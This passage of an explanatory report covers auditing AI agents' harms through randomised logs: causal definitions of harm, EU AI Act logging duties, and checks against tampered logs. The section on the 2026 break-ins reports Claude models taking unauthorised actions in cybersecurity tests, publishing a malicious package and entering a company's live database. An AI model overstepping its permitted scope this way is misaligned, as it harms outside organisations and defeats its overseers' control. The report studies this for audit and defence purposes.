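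Details recorded before the decision (*covariates*) can narrow the range. Suppose half the complaints concern lost parcels, which the agent is good at replacing, and half concern parcels left at the wrong address, which employees are good at tracing.

| Complaint | Unresolved if the agent handles it | Unresolved if an employee does | Customers harmed by the agent's handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost parcel | 10% | 50% | 0% to 10% |
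| Wrong address | 50% | 10% | 40% to 50% |
| All complaints | 30% | 30% | 20% to 30% |

The auditor now knows that the agent's handling harms at least 20% of customers, even though its average effect is zero. The upper end stays at 30%, but it would fall if the two rates added up to more than 100% for some type of complaint.

Kallus applied this method to a French experiment on job counselling. Moving people from privately run to publicly run counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. Without covariates, the data were consistent with nobody being harmed by the change. Adding covariates raised the lower limit on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public. Kallus could not identify them, and suggests starting with groups for whom the change lowers the average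 outcome.

When the action probabilities are recorded, mistakes in the model that uses the covariates may make the range wider than necessary, but in large samples the range still contains the true value. The range shrinks to a single number only if, among cases with the same covariates, one of the two actions always has the same result.

Zhang shows that re-running an agent on the same task to compare outcomes with and without a tool is misleading, because agents behave partly at random. Suppose the tool doesn't change an agent's success rate, which is 50% either way. If the two runs in each pair are independent, the agent will succeed without the tool and fail with it in 25% of pairs. If the runs share random numbers, that figure could be anything from 0% to 50%.

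Zhang suggests estimating the share of tasks on which the agent's *expected* success falls. This requires many runs per task. With only three runs with the tool and three without, the useless tool would appear to lower success on about 34% of tasks, and adding more tasks would not correct the error.

### Harm compared with what

Two formal definitions of harm to an individual disagree about the right comparison. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. If U measures how well off the person is, y is the actual outcome and y* is a possible outcome under the default action, then

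harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where the sum covers every possible y*. Outcomes under the default that are no better than the actual one add nothing.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it.

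A randomised trial of either treatment would show 80% survival with treatment and 50% without. From those figures alone, the share of patients harmed could be anything from 0% to 20%. An analyst has to know how the treatments work to tell them apart.

An analyst who assumes the wrong causal mechanism can miss the harm. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose that lenders publish a causal diagram before using an algorithm. Lenders would then use the diagram to calculate the share of decisions that would change if each applicant's gender were switched and the switch could affect the decision only through prohibited routes. In a test on simulated loan applicants, Kareem and Çeliktaş calculated a share of 43%. When they left the direct link from gender to approval out of the diagram, the result fell to 1.2%.

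In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, the treatment is compared with itself, so it doesn't count as harmful. Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and some alternative would have caused a better outcome. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip.

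Richens and colleagues reply that the doctor's case only shows that we need to choose a sensible default, such as no treatment. They also argue that if we compare an action with every alternative, we count too much as harm. A patient who dies after treatment 1 might have lived with treatment 2, but doctors would not usually say that treatment 1 harmed that patient.

The approach of Richens and colleagues is easier to use for audits because the target policy can serve as the default. The auditor has to name that policy, because "the agent caused 135 wrongful payments" means little without "compared with escalating every claim".

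Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on which alternatives are considered. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the manufacturer can argue that the swerve was justified. Bob claims that he would have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. A log of random choices between swerving and carrying on would contain no evidence about what happens when the car alerts the driver.

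Both definitions also have to deal with cases where someone else would have done the same damage. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Alice harmed Bob, even though he would have lost the clubs anyway. They handle this by measuring only Alice's direct effect, with Eve's behaviour held fixed. A randomised log measures the total effect, including everyone's reactions. If two agents can charge the same account, and each would make a wrongful charge if the other didn't, randomly blocking one of them would show no effect on the customer's losses, and an auditor who reported that the agent was harmless would be wrong.

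### Harms missing from the log

The retailer can measure its own losses by opening returned boxes, but it often learns about harm to customers only if they report it. Suppose 4% of customers with delivery complaints are charged twice for a replacement, whether an employee or the agent handles the complaint. Half of the overcharged customers who dealt with an employee report the mistake, but only a quarter of those who dealt with the agent do. The logged rates are then 2% for employees and 1% for the agent, so the agent appears to halve the harm. The auditor can still estimate differences in *reported* harm, but these aren't reliable evidence about actual harm unless people are equally likely to report it after either action.

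A better remedy is to contact a random sample of customers, whether or not they complained, and record the probability of contacting each one. A customer who had a 0.1 chance of getting an employee and a 0.05 chance of being called would represent 1/(0.1 × 0.05), or 200 customers. If a fifth of those called don't answer, and the auditor assumes nothing about them, the range of possible harm rates is 20 percentage points wide.

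Some harms take longer to appear than any practical waiting period. An auditor can report harm that appears within 30, 90 or 365 days of a decision, using only decisions at least that old, but a log that began last year contains no direct evidence about harm that takes five years to appear.

Agents can also harm people who never used them. If a refund agent blames couriers for broken kettles, some couriers may lose work. If the log links each claim to its courier, the auditor can treat lost work as another outcome, provided the loss can be traced to particular claims. If a courier loses work only after 20 such reports, the retailer would have to randomise the agent's behaviour by courier rather than by claim. When nobody can list the people affected, the log supports conclusions only about those it covers.

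### When people and agents respond to the policy

The log shows how a customer reacts to the agent's decision on their own claim, but not how customers would behave once they knew the policy had changed. Employees in the refund example miss a quarter of false claims. If reviewing every claim deterred customers enough to cut the share of false claims from 2% to 1%, employees would wrongly pay 0.25% of claims, half the 0.5% estimated from the log. If customers learned that the agent approved everything, the share of false claims might rise to 5%, and the agent would wrongly pay all of them.

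Employees may also respond. A team that checks 1,000 escalated claims carefully might rush through 10,000. If it missed three-quarters of the false ones, the rate would be 1.5%. Kallus's ranges and the estimators described earlier all assume that one person's outcome does not depend on the action taken for someone else. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*.

Agents that compete for the same things can interfere with one another even more strongly. Suppose 200 customers want the last 100 replacement kettles. For a random half of them, the agent reserves a kettle immediately, and for the others it asks a question first. The first group gets all 100 kettles. An auditor would conclude that immediate reservation reduces the share of customers without a kettle from 100% to 0%, but if the agent did this for everyone, half would still go without.

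The log is still useful for estimating the effects of small changes. If the retailer raises the escalation rate from 10% to 12%, customers will probably not notice and employees can probably handle the extra work, so the estimate should be close. To study larger changes, the retailer could randomise whole shops, each with its own staff and stock, and keep each shop on one policy for months. This would capture the effects of workload, local shortages and customers learning their shop's policy. The estimate would be less precise, because 40 shops provide only 40 random draws, however many claims they handle. If agents from different companies affect one another, no single company can run the necessary experiment.

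The mix of claims can change too, even if nobody responds to the policy. Suppose employees wrongly pay 0.4% of claims for ordinary goods and 0.9% of claims for electronics. If electronics make up a fifth of claims, the overall rate is 0.5%. If that share grows to half, the auditor can reweight the two groups and predict 0.65%. Kallus recommends such reweighting when recorded covariates explain the difference between the people studied and the people of interest. Reweighting would fail if next year's false claims used a method employees had never seen.

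### The break-ins of 2026

Some of the worst harms come from actions that nobody expected an agent to take. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

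In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One, belonging to a security company, leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had no prior indication that this company existed. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, so a log that relied on victims' reports would have recorded no harm to them.

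Those systems would not have installed the package if the model had not published it, and showing this takes no statistical estimate. It is harder to work out why the model published it and whether it would do so again. A randomised log could not help much with this, because no operator would put "publish a malicious package" on a list of permitted actions and draw it at random. A randomiser also covers only the choices that pass through it. If the list contains "run a command", that single permitted action can cover thousands of very different commands, including some that nobody has thought of.

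Investigators therefore have to work from the records of the incident itself. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This work required complete records of what the models saw and did, but not action probabilities.

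In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later tested this explanation for Mythos 5 by showing the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration error. An auditor should be similarly cautious about an agent's recorded reasons for approving a refund.

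Anthropic also restarted the models from saved points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing what they had seen. This is re-running, and it can estimate the effect of a change on a model's behaviour:

- A different model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays, and in none when the company had a made-up name.
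- Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, just before it settled on its plan. It still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time.
- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

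These experiments measure what the models would do, not how much damage would follow. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems. The replays also began partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing what it had already started. When Anthropic built new simulations of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. But these simulations were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so neither figure estimates how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

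Correcting the configuration error would not remove the risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

Randomisation could still help with the warning signs. In a properly sealed environment, a developer could randomise how often a model receives a reminder of its scope and measure how often it tries to get out. These attempts are common enough that the log would give a good estimate of the reminders' effect on them. The log would be far less informative about real break-ins, since Anthropic's first search found only six such runs among 141,006, and four of those were repeats of the same test.

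## What current rules require and how a log could be checked

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some companies to keep automatic logs. Its articles on logging, monitoring and enforcement do not mention action probabilities or random choices. A company could therefore comply with them fully and still have a log that nobody could use to estimate what a different policy would have done.

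### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit, set prices for life and health insurance, or decide who gets public benefits, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law marked up with the July 2026 changes. An agent that refunds kettles is not on the list, but a similar agent that handled benefit claims would be.

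| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | The provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
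| 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | The provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

Article 12 gives little detail about what counts as an event. Logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the company mostly decides what to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, for which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists minimum contents: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Even this list does not include how likely the system was to do something else.

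Six months is also short for an audit. If the refund retailer deleted records at that age, it would have records of about 5,000 claims at any time instead of 10,000, and the standard error for "escalate every claim" would rise from 0.22 to 0.31 percentage points. Nobody could study harms that take a year to appear. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could expect more than six months. But data protection law can force a company to delete records before six months.

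Article 73 comes closest to addressing causation, because it requires a provider to report a serious incident once the provider has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. A randomised log cannot determine whether the system caused a particular incident, so investigators have to rely on the details of the case.

The Act also gives people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A randomiser would complicate this, because if a random draw sent a benefit claim to a slow manual review, an honest explanation would have to mention the draw.

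The duties on high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which set these dates, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Most systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring under Article 72, in which it could recommend randomised logging without any change in the law.

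### Powers to demand data

The European Commission has separate powers over *general-purpose models*, the models behind products such as ChatGPT. It can demand information from the developer, test the model directly, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Testing a model is a form of re-running, so it would not show how employees or customers would have responded.

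The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office further powers over many systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The Office can appoint outside auditors and order the company to keep any data needed to assess compliance. Osborne Clarke's text uses the word "retain", so an order would protect an existing record of random choices but probably couldn't make a company start randomising. Another new article offers a better route, because it lets a company under investigation propose commitments that the AI Office can make binding. A developer could offer to randomise and log a few specified decisions.

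The EU's Digital Services Act does more for outside researchers, but only on very large online platforms and search engines. Cen and Alur note that it requires annual independent audits, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, and gives researchers special access so that they can look for problems regulators may not have considered. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request a platform's data to study risks to society. That data could include the results of an experiment like Twitter's unranked timeline, if the platform had run one, but not probabilities the platform had never recorded.

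American state laws are further from this kind of audit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on developers of the most powerful models, who must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. A developer can publish a safety plan and report incidents without knowing the probability of any action, so an auditor estimating counterfactual harm would depend on what the developer had chosen to log.

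### Logging standards

Technical standards will fill in much of what Article 12 leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. VDE, a German engineering association, lists topics for the European draft that include choosing which events to log, monitoring after sale, and special provisions for biometric identification. None of these is specifically about random choices, but a company could log the probabilities by treating each random choice as an event.

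OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI that include fields for the model's name, the tool it called, and sampling settings such as the random seed. These fields are useful for re-running a model, but nobody can calculate the probability of a refund from the settings alone, for the same reason that a token's probability misled the auditor of "always refund".

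Companies' current habits also give little reason to expect that they will add the missing fields unprompted. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but omit how people supervised or corrected the system. At the refund desk, such a log would not show whether an employee examined an escalated claim or just clicked "pay". In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for fairness, privacy or similar principles, and found that even these developers did not log the measurements an auditor would need to check those principles.

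### Checking the recorded probabilities

A rule that did require action probabilities would also have to deal with companies that record them wrongly, some by mistake and some perhaps on purpose. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a reminder that companies can engineer good results on a test. The AI Act sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect information, but an authority must first notice that the information is incorrect.

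The simplest check compares how often an action occurred with how often it should have. Suppose a larger retailer logs 100,000 refund decisions, each with a recorded escalation probability of 0.02. About 2,000 claims should be escalated, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 44. If the log contains only 1,700 escalations, the shortfall is nearly seven standard deviations. Chance would produce a shortfall that large in fewer than one in a billion logs, so something is wrong. Perhaps a later rule has been cancelling escalations when employees are busy. If the true probability was 0.017, each escalated claim should have a weight of about 59 (1/0.017) instead of 50 (1/0.02), and an auditor who used 50 would underestimate wrongful payments under "escalate every claim" by 15%.

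When probabilities vary from record to record, the same check becomes

z = (times the action occurred − Σᵢ pᵢ) / √( Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

where pᵢ is the action's recorded probability in record i. If the log is right, z will usually lie between −2 and 2.

The auditor should also run the check within groups, because errors in different groups can cancel out in the total. Suppose half the claims have a recorded probability of 0.01 and half 0.03, so the auditor expects 500 escalations in the first half and 1,500 in the second. A faulty randomiser that used 0.02 for every claim would produce about 1,000 in each. The total would be close to the expected 2,000, but the first group would be about 22 standard deviations too high and the second about 13 too low.

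An auditor must decide how large a discrepancy counts as a failure. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a court case. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the log is accurate, and the threshold for rejecting it determines how often honest companies are accused. With a threshold of three standard deviations, about one honest log in 370 would fail, so an auditor who tests 370 groups within one honest log should expect about one false alarm. The threshold also determines how much a dishonest company can hide. At three standard deviations, the company could suppress about 130 of the 2,000 escalations without failing the check on the total.

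The other basic check is that the importance weights average about 1. When the target policy always takes one action, this is equivalent to the frequency check. For "escalate every claim", 1,700 escalations with a weight of 50 each give an average of 1,700 × 50 / 100,000, or 0.85. The weight check also works for target policies that mix actions or cover several steps. A low average is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove dishonesty, because it can also come from missing overlap, as with the gift-card claims, or from chance, as with Criteo's banners.

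### Tampering that these checks miss

Both checks test whether the actions match the probabilities. A company that wants its agent to look harmless can leave that match intact.

Suppose the retailer's log starts out accurate. It contains 98,000 approvals, including 1,960 wrongful payments, and 2,000 escalations, including 10 wrongful payments. The retailer then deletes 980 of the wrongful approvals. The estimated rate of wrongful payment under "approve every claim" falls from 2% to about 1%. The expected number of escalations in the remaining 99,020 records is about 1,980. The actual number is 2,000, which is less than half a standard deviation higher.

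Changing outcomes is even harder to notice. If the retailer keeps those 980 records but marks the boxes as full, the estimate is again halved, while every count and weight stays the same.

The retailer could also repeat draws until it likes the result. Employees in this example miss a quarter of the false claims they see. With a single random draw, about 40 of the 2,000 escalated claims would be false, and employees would wrongly pay 10. Suppose the retailer instead uses a private fraud score to repeat draws until 200 of the 2,000 are false. Employees then wrongly pay 50. The estimated share of claims wrongly paid under "escalate every claim" rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, compared with 1.8% under "approve every claim", so escalation appears to make matters worse.

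An alert auditor might catch this one by comparing facts that were settled before the draw. A claim is true or false before anyone handles it, so the share of false claims should be about the same among escalated claims as among approved ones. Here the shares are 10% and 1.8%. But a retailer that selected based on something missing from the log, such as which employee was on duty, would pass this check too.

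### Committing to the draws in advance

Computer scientists and lawyers have proposed stronger protection against manipulated draws. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued that an organisation should commit to its decision rule before using it and be able to prove afterwards that it followed the rule, even if the rule stays secret. One of their examples is the US immigrant visa lottery. In 2011, because of a programming error, about 90% of the winners had applied in the first two days of a month-long entry period, and the government had to cancel the results and draw again.

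The basic tool is a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short string called a *digest*. Changing one character of the file produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A company can therefore publish a digest today and release the file next year, and anyone can then confirm that the file hasn't changed.

At the refund desk, the procedure could work like this:

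1. Before the year begins, the retailer chooses a secret random number, the *seed*. It gives a regulator the digest of a file containing the seed, the randomiser's code and the rule that sets the probabilities.
2. When a claim reaches the payment decision, the software saves the context, the permitted actions and their probabilities, and sends the regulator a digest of that record.
3. The software waits for the next number from a public source that nobody can predict, such as the randomness beacon run by the US standards agency NIST, which publishes one every minute.
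4. It combines the seed, the public number and the claim number to produce a number between 0 and 1, which selects the action.
5. After the year ends, the retailer gives the seed to the auditor, who checks the digests and recalculates every draw.

The secret seed keeps customers from working out when the agent will approve a false claim, and the public number keeps the retailer from choosing a convenient seed. Without the public number, a retailer that already had a batch of claims and could guess how they would turn out might try 1,000 seeds and keep the one that made escalation look worst. This would typically move an estimate by about three standard errors, enough to raise the estimate for "escalate every claim" from 0.5% to about 1%. Sending the digest before the public number appears stops the retailer from adjusting the probabilities once it knows the draw.

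One remaining loophole is that the retailer could abandon a claim when the draw results in "escalate" and reopen it under a new number. With an escalation probability of 0.02, a single retry would produce an approval 98% of the time. But the regulator would hold digests for about 2,000 abandoned claims. A rule would need to count every record a company has lodged, including abandoned ones, and allow only one draw per claim.

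A regulator could also have an independent organisation run the randomiser. The retailer would send it the claim number, the probabilities and a digest of the context, and receive a signed draw. The organisation would never see the chat or the photographs, and its own list of draws would show any repeats. This is simpler than managing seeds, but every refund would depend on an outside service. The retailer would need a fixed rule for failures, such as escalating every claim and recording a probability of 1 until the service returns. The retailer could still ignore the draw, so the auditor would have to check what happened to the money.

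### Protecting records and outcomes

Honest draws are of little use if the retailer can edit the log afterwards. An *append-only log* allows new entries but no changes to old ones. A common design is the *Merkle tree*. Software computes a digest of each record, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest stands for the whole log. Changing or removing any record changes that final digest, so if the retailer has already lodged it with a regulator, the regulator can detect the change. To prove that one record belongs to a log of 100,000, the retailer needs to supply only 17 other digests.

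Outcomes need the same protection. When the warehouse opens a box, the result should be logged as a new entry that points to the original decision, and any correction should be another dated entry. An auditor can then see if a claim first marked "box empty" was changed to "box full" the week before the audit.

Kareem and Çeliktaş built a prototype of this kind for lending decisions. It signs a record of each decision, combines the records in a Merkle tree, and links each tree to the one before. It produced about 4,120 records a second using 32 parallel processes on one server. At that rate, recording 100,000 refund decisions would take less than half a minute. However, the prototype assumes that the company writing the records is honest, which is the assumption an auditor most needs to avoid.

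An append-only log cannot remove that problem, because it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Li's test system stores a digest of the list of available tools with its records, so that a reader can detect later changes. Li warns that such digests do not prove that an untrusted logger recorded the truth. A digest of the whole log also does not show that the retailer entered every claim.

To find missing or false entries, the auditor needs records that the retailer does not control. The bank has a record of every refund it paid. If the retailer never logged 980 of its 98,000 approvals, 1% of the refunds on the bank's list have no matching entry. An auditor who picks 300 refunds at random from that list has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was never logged. The auditor has to sample from the bank's list because a sample from the retailer's log cannot include a missing entry.

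Outside evidence can test outcomes as well. A courier that weighs parcels would know if a box that should hold a returned kettle weighed almost nothing. If the retailer had falsely marked 980 of the 98,000 approved boxes as full, checking 300 of the approved boxes at random against the courier's weights would again have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false entry. Customers can help detect other harms. If each customer receives the claim number and a digest of the record when the agent decides, the auditor can contact a random sample of customers and compare their copies with the log.

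### Recomputing what the model wrote

An auditor may also want to know whether the model named in the log handled the claims. Suppose a developer says that all the records come from its best model, but the developer switched to a cheaper one on busy days. The draws and probabilities could all be genuine, and the log would still mix two agents under one name.

An auditor can check a log by giving the model the saved context again and comparing its output with the record. Any mismatch in the randomiser's output is a failure, because the randomiser is a short piece of ordinary code. A language model is harder to test because rounding can slightly change its text on a second run, even if the company is honest. The auditor therefore has to allow small differences to avoid accusing honest companies, but accepting any plausible text would leave the use of a cheaper model undetected.

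Work on *inference verification* tries to distinguish these cases. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares the tokens a provider returned with those a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same random seed. With the seed fixed, an honest provider's tokens differ little from the copy's, so an auditor can measure whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain. About 300 tokens of output were enough to reliably detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money.

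This test is promising, and an auditor could apply it to a random sample of records instead of the whole log. If 2% of the claims had gone to another model, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. But the test requires the seed, the full text the model received and wrote, and a copy of the exact model. A retailer that rents a closed model has at most its own prompts, so the developer or a trusted third party would have to run the test. The developer would also have to keep old versions of its models for as long as auditors might need them.

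An estimate for "escalate every claim" doesn't require recomputation, because it doesn't depend on which model made the proposal. Recomputation matters when the auditor wants to identify the model responsible or evaluate a policy of always following that model's proposals.

### What a logging rule would have to specify

Article 12's requirement to record "events" would be too vague to ensure that a log passes these checks. A regulator would have to specify at least the following fields. The last column gives examples for the refund desk.

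| Field | What the rule must settle | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Which decisions companies must randomise, and which they must leave alone | The choice to pay or escalate, for claims under $200 |
| Record number and time | That numbers run in sequence, with one draw per case | Claim 48213, with any reopened claim linked to it |
| Context | What to save, including anything that the target policies might depend on | Chat, photographs, order history and tool results |
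| System version | Which parts to identify, and how long to keep old versions | Model, prompt, tools, sampling settings and randomiser code |
| Permitted actions | Who removes forbidden actions, and that this happens before the draw | Approve or escalate, because the kettle is out of stock |
| Proposal | Whether to record the model's own choice separately from the draw | Approve |
| Probabilities | A figure for every permitted action, taken from the randomiser, with a minimum | Approve 0.9, escalate 0.1 |
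| Proof of the draw | Where the random number comes from, and who holds the digests | Seed digest, public number and the time of each |
| Action carried out | That overrides get their own entry, with a reason | Escalated, with no override |
| Outcome | Which harms to measure, who measures them, and one waiting period for all actions | Contents of the returned box after 90 days, checked against the courier's weight |
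| Missing outcomes | How to mark cases that nobody could follow up | Customer never returned the box |
| Failures | What the system does when the randomiser is unavailable | Escalate, with a recorded probability of 1 |
| Retention | A period that starts when the outcome is due, not when the agent decides | Two years after the 90 days end |
| Access | Who may see full records, and who may see only actions, probabilities and outcomes | The regulator's auditor sees the chats, and outside researchers do not |

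## What randomising and logging would cost

Most of the fields in a logging rule are easy to record. The main drawback is that random draws sometimes make an agent take an action it would otherwise have avoided, and some of those actions turn out worse.

### Harm from the random draws

Suppose an agent's usual action harms 0.5% of the people it deals with, and the alternative harms 2%. If a randomiser picks the alternative 1% of the time, the number of extra people harmed over a million decisions is

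1,000,000 × 0.01 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 150

The usual action alone would have harmed 5,000 people, so the 150 more harmed by randomising are a 3% increase. If the log then helps the operator cut the usual rate of harm from 0.5% to 0.485%, the next million decisions will harm 150 fewer people, which offsets the increase. But that benefit goes to later customers, not to the 150 people harmed by randomising.

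At the refund desk, the alternative action is to escalate a claim, which makes a wrongful payment less likely. Escalating 1,000 of the 10,000 claims prevents about 15 wrongful payments, which saves $1,275 if refunds average $85. If each review costs $6 of an employee's time, the retailer spends $6,000, so a year of data costs it about $4,700 after the savings. About 980 of the escalated claims are honest, and those customers wait longer for their money. Most will hardly notice the delay, but it will matter to customers who need the refund for groceries that week.

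Randomising had little downside for Bing and MSN, but a badly chosen ad or article can't hurt anyone much. Agents also make repeated decisions about the same people. If an agent makes 50 decisions about someone and randomises each with 1% probability, that person has about a 40% chance of getting at least one random decision.

### Consent and equal treatment

Doctors may randomise patients between treatments only when experts are uncertain which is better, a condition called *clinical equipoise*, and they normally need each patient's consent. An alternative known to harm four times as many people doesn't meet the equipoise condition. The refund desk might meet it at first, because nobody knows before the log exists whether employees catch enough false claims to justify the wait.

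Uncertainty about which action is better doesn't last, though. A medical trial ends when the answer is clear, but a logging duty could run for years. Once the retailer has established from the log that escalation cuts wrongful payments from 2% to 0.5%, it needs another reason to keep randomising, such as evidence that fraud methods are changing. A sensible rule would set a date for reviewing the probabilities.

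Asking for consent makes it difficult to get good data. If the retailer randomised only customers who agreed to it, people with false claims would presumably refuse, and the estimate would cover only honest volunteers. But a line in the terms of service is not consent in the medical sense. When the stakes are small, a better model is probably the random customs check, which everyone knows about without having consented to it. The retailer could announce that it reviews some claims at random and pay a few dollars to honest customers whose refunds it delays. This would not be enough for an agent that handles medical care or benefit claims.

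Collecting data for off-policy evaluation is itself an experiment, because the logging policy runs on real people. Douglas and colleagues present the method as especially useful where live experiments are expensive or unethical, but that advantage applies only to the target policy, which nobody has to deploy.

Some people will also object that randomising treats customers with identical claims differently. But those customers had the same chance of each outcome before the draw, and language models already treat identical requests differently without anyone recording it. This defence is weaker when the law entitles someone to a particular result. An agency might be able to pick valid benefit claims at random for a second review, but it could hardly refuse some of them at random.

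The chance of review may also be unequal. If it depends on how suspicious the agent rates each person, and the agent gives higher ratings to people from certain neighbourhoods, those people will wait more often. An auditor can at least check for this by comparing the recorded probabilities across neighbourhoods.

### Limiting the damage

An operator can avoid much of the harm by choosing carefully which actions to randomise. In Jiapeng Li's simulated office, some permitted actions were unsafe, such as closing a ticket without a current approval. The operator should therefore leave unsafe actions out of the random draws even if they are permitted, along with any that can't be undone. This would allow holding a payment for a day but might rule out deleting an account.

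The operator could instead randomise only close calls, where it predicts that the two actions' harm rates differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the predictions are right, taking the alternative in 1% of these cases adds at most 20 harms per million close calls. However, the log has no overlap in cases where the agent was confident, and confident mistakes are among those an auditor most wants to find. As a compromise, the operator could take the alternative with probability 0.2 in close calls and 0.01 elsewhere.

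The operator can also randomise only towards caution. The refund desk could randomly escalate some claims that the agent would approve, but never approve one that the agent would escalate. Escalation then has a positive probability for every claim, so the auditor can still estimate how many wrongful payments more caution would have prevented. The auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent escalates too often. The cautious action also isn't always obvious, since freezing a bank account may stop a fraud or leave someone unable to pay the rent.

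Choosing probabilities only for precision can be harmful. In tests for *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a method that did this had more than 1.5 times the safety cost of running the target policy. A method with a safety limit had lower variance and a lower safety cost than running the target policy. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) found that a safety limit reduced precision only slightly when the results of one action gave information about others. Both results for safety limits are encouraging, but they come from test problems in which the researchers could measure the safety cost directly.

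Precision and safety can also pull in opposite directions. Douglas and colleagues proved that, for a known target policy, plain weighting is most precise when the logging policy takes each action in proportion to

π(a | x) × √q(x, a)

where q is the action's average outcome, here the chance of a click or a stream. Such a policy also earns at least as much as the target policy, so a music service gets better data and happier listeners. When the outcome is a harm, the same formula favours the harmful action. Take the policy "escalate a random half of all claims", with wrongful payments on 2% of approvals and 0.5% of escalations. The most precise logging policy approves two-thirds of claims. This cuts the variance by about 10% compared with running the target policy, but raises the wrongful payment rate from 1.25% to 1.5%.

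Binshuang Li found that overlap depends on how often the logging policy takes the target policy's actions, not simply on how random it is. In simulations by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a policy that chose among ten promising items were as informative as 100,000 drawn uniformly from all the items. The target policy in that test also favoured the best ten, so most of the uniform draws went to items it would never recommend.

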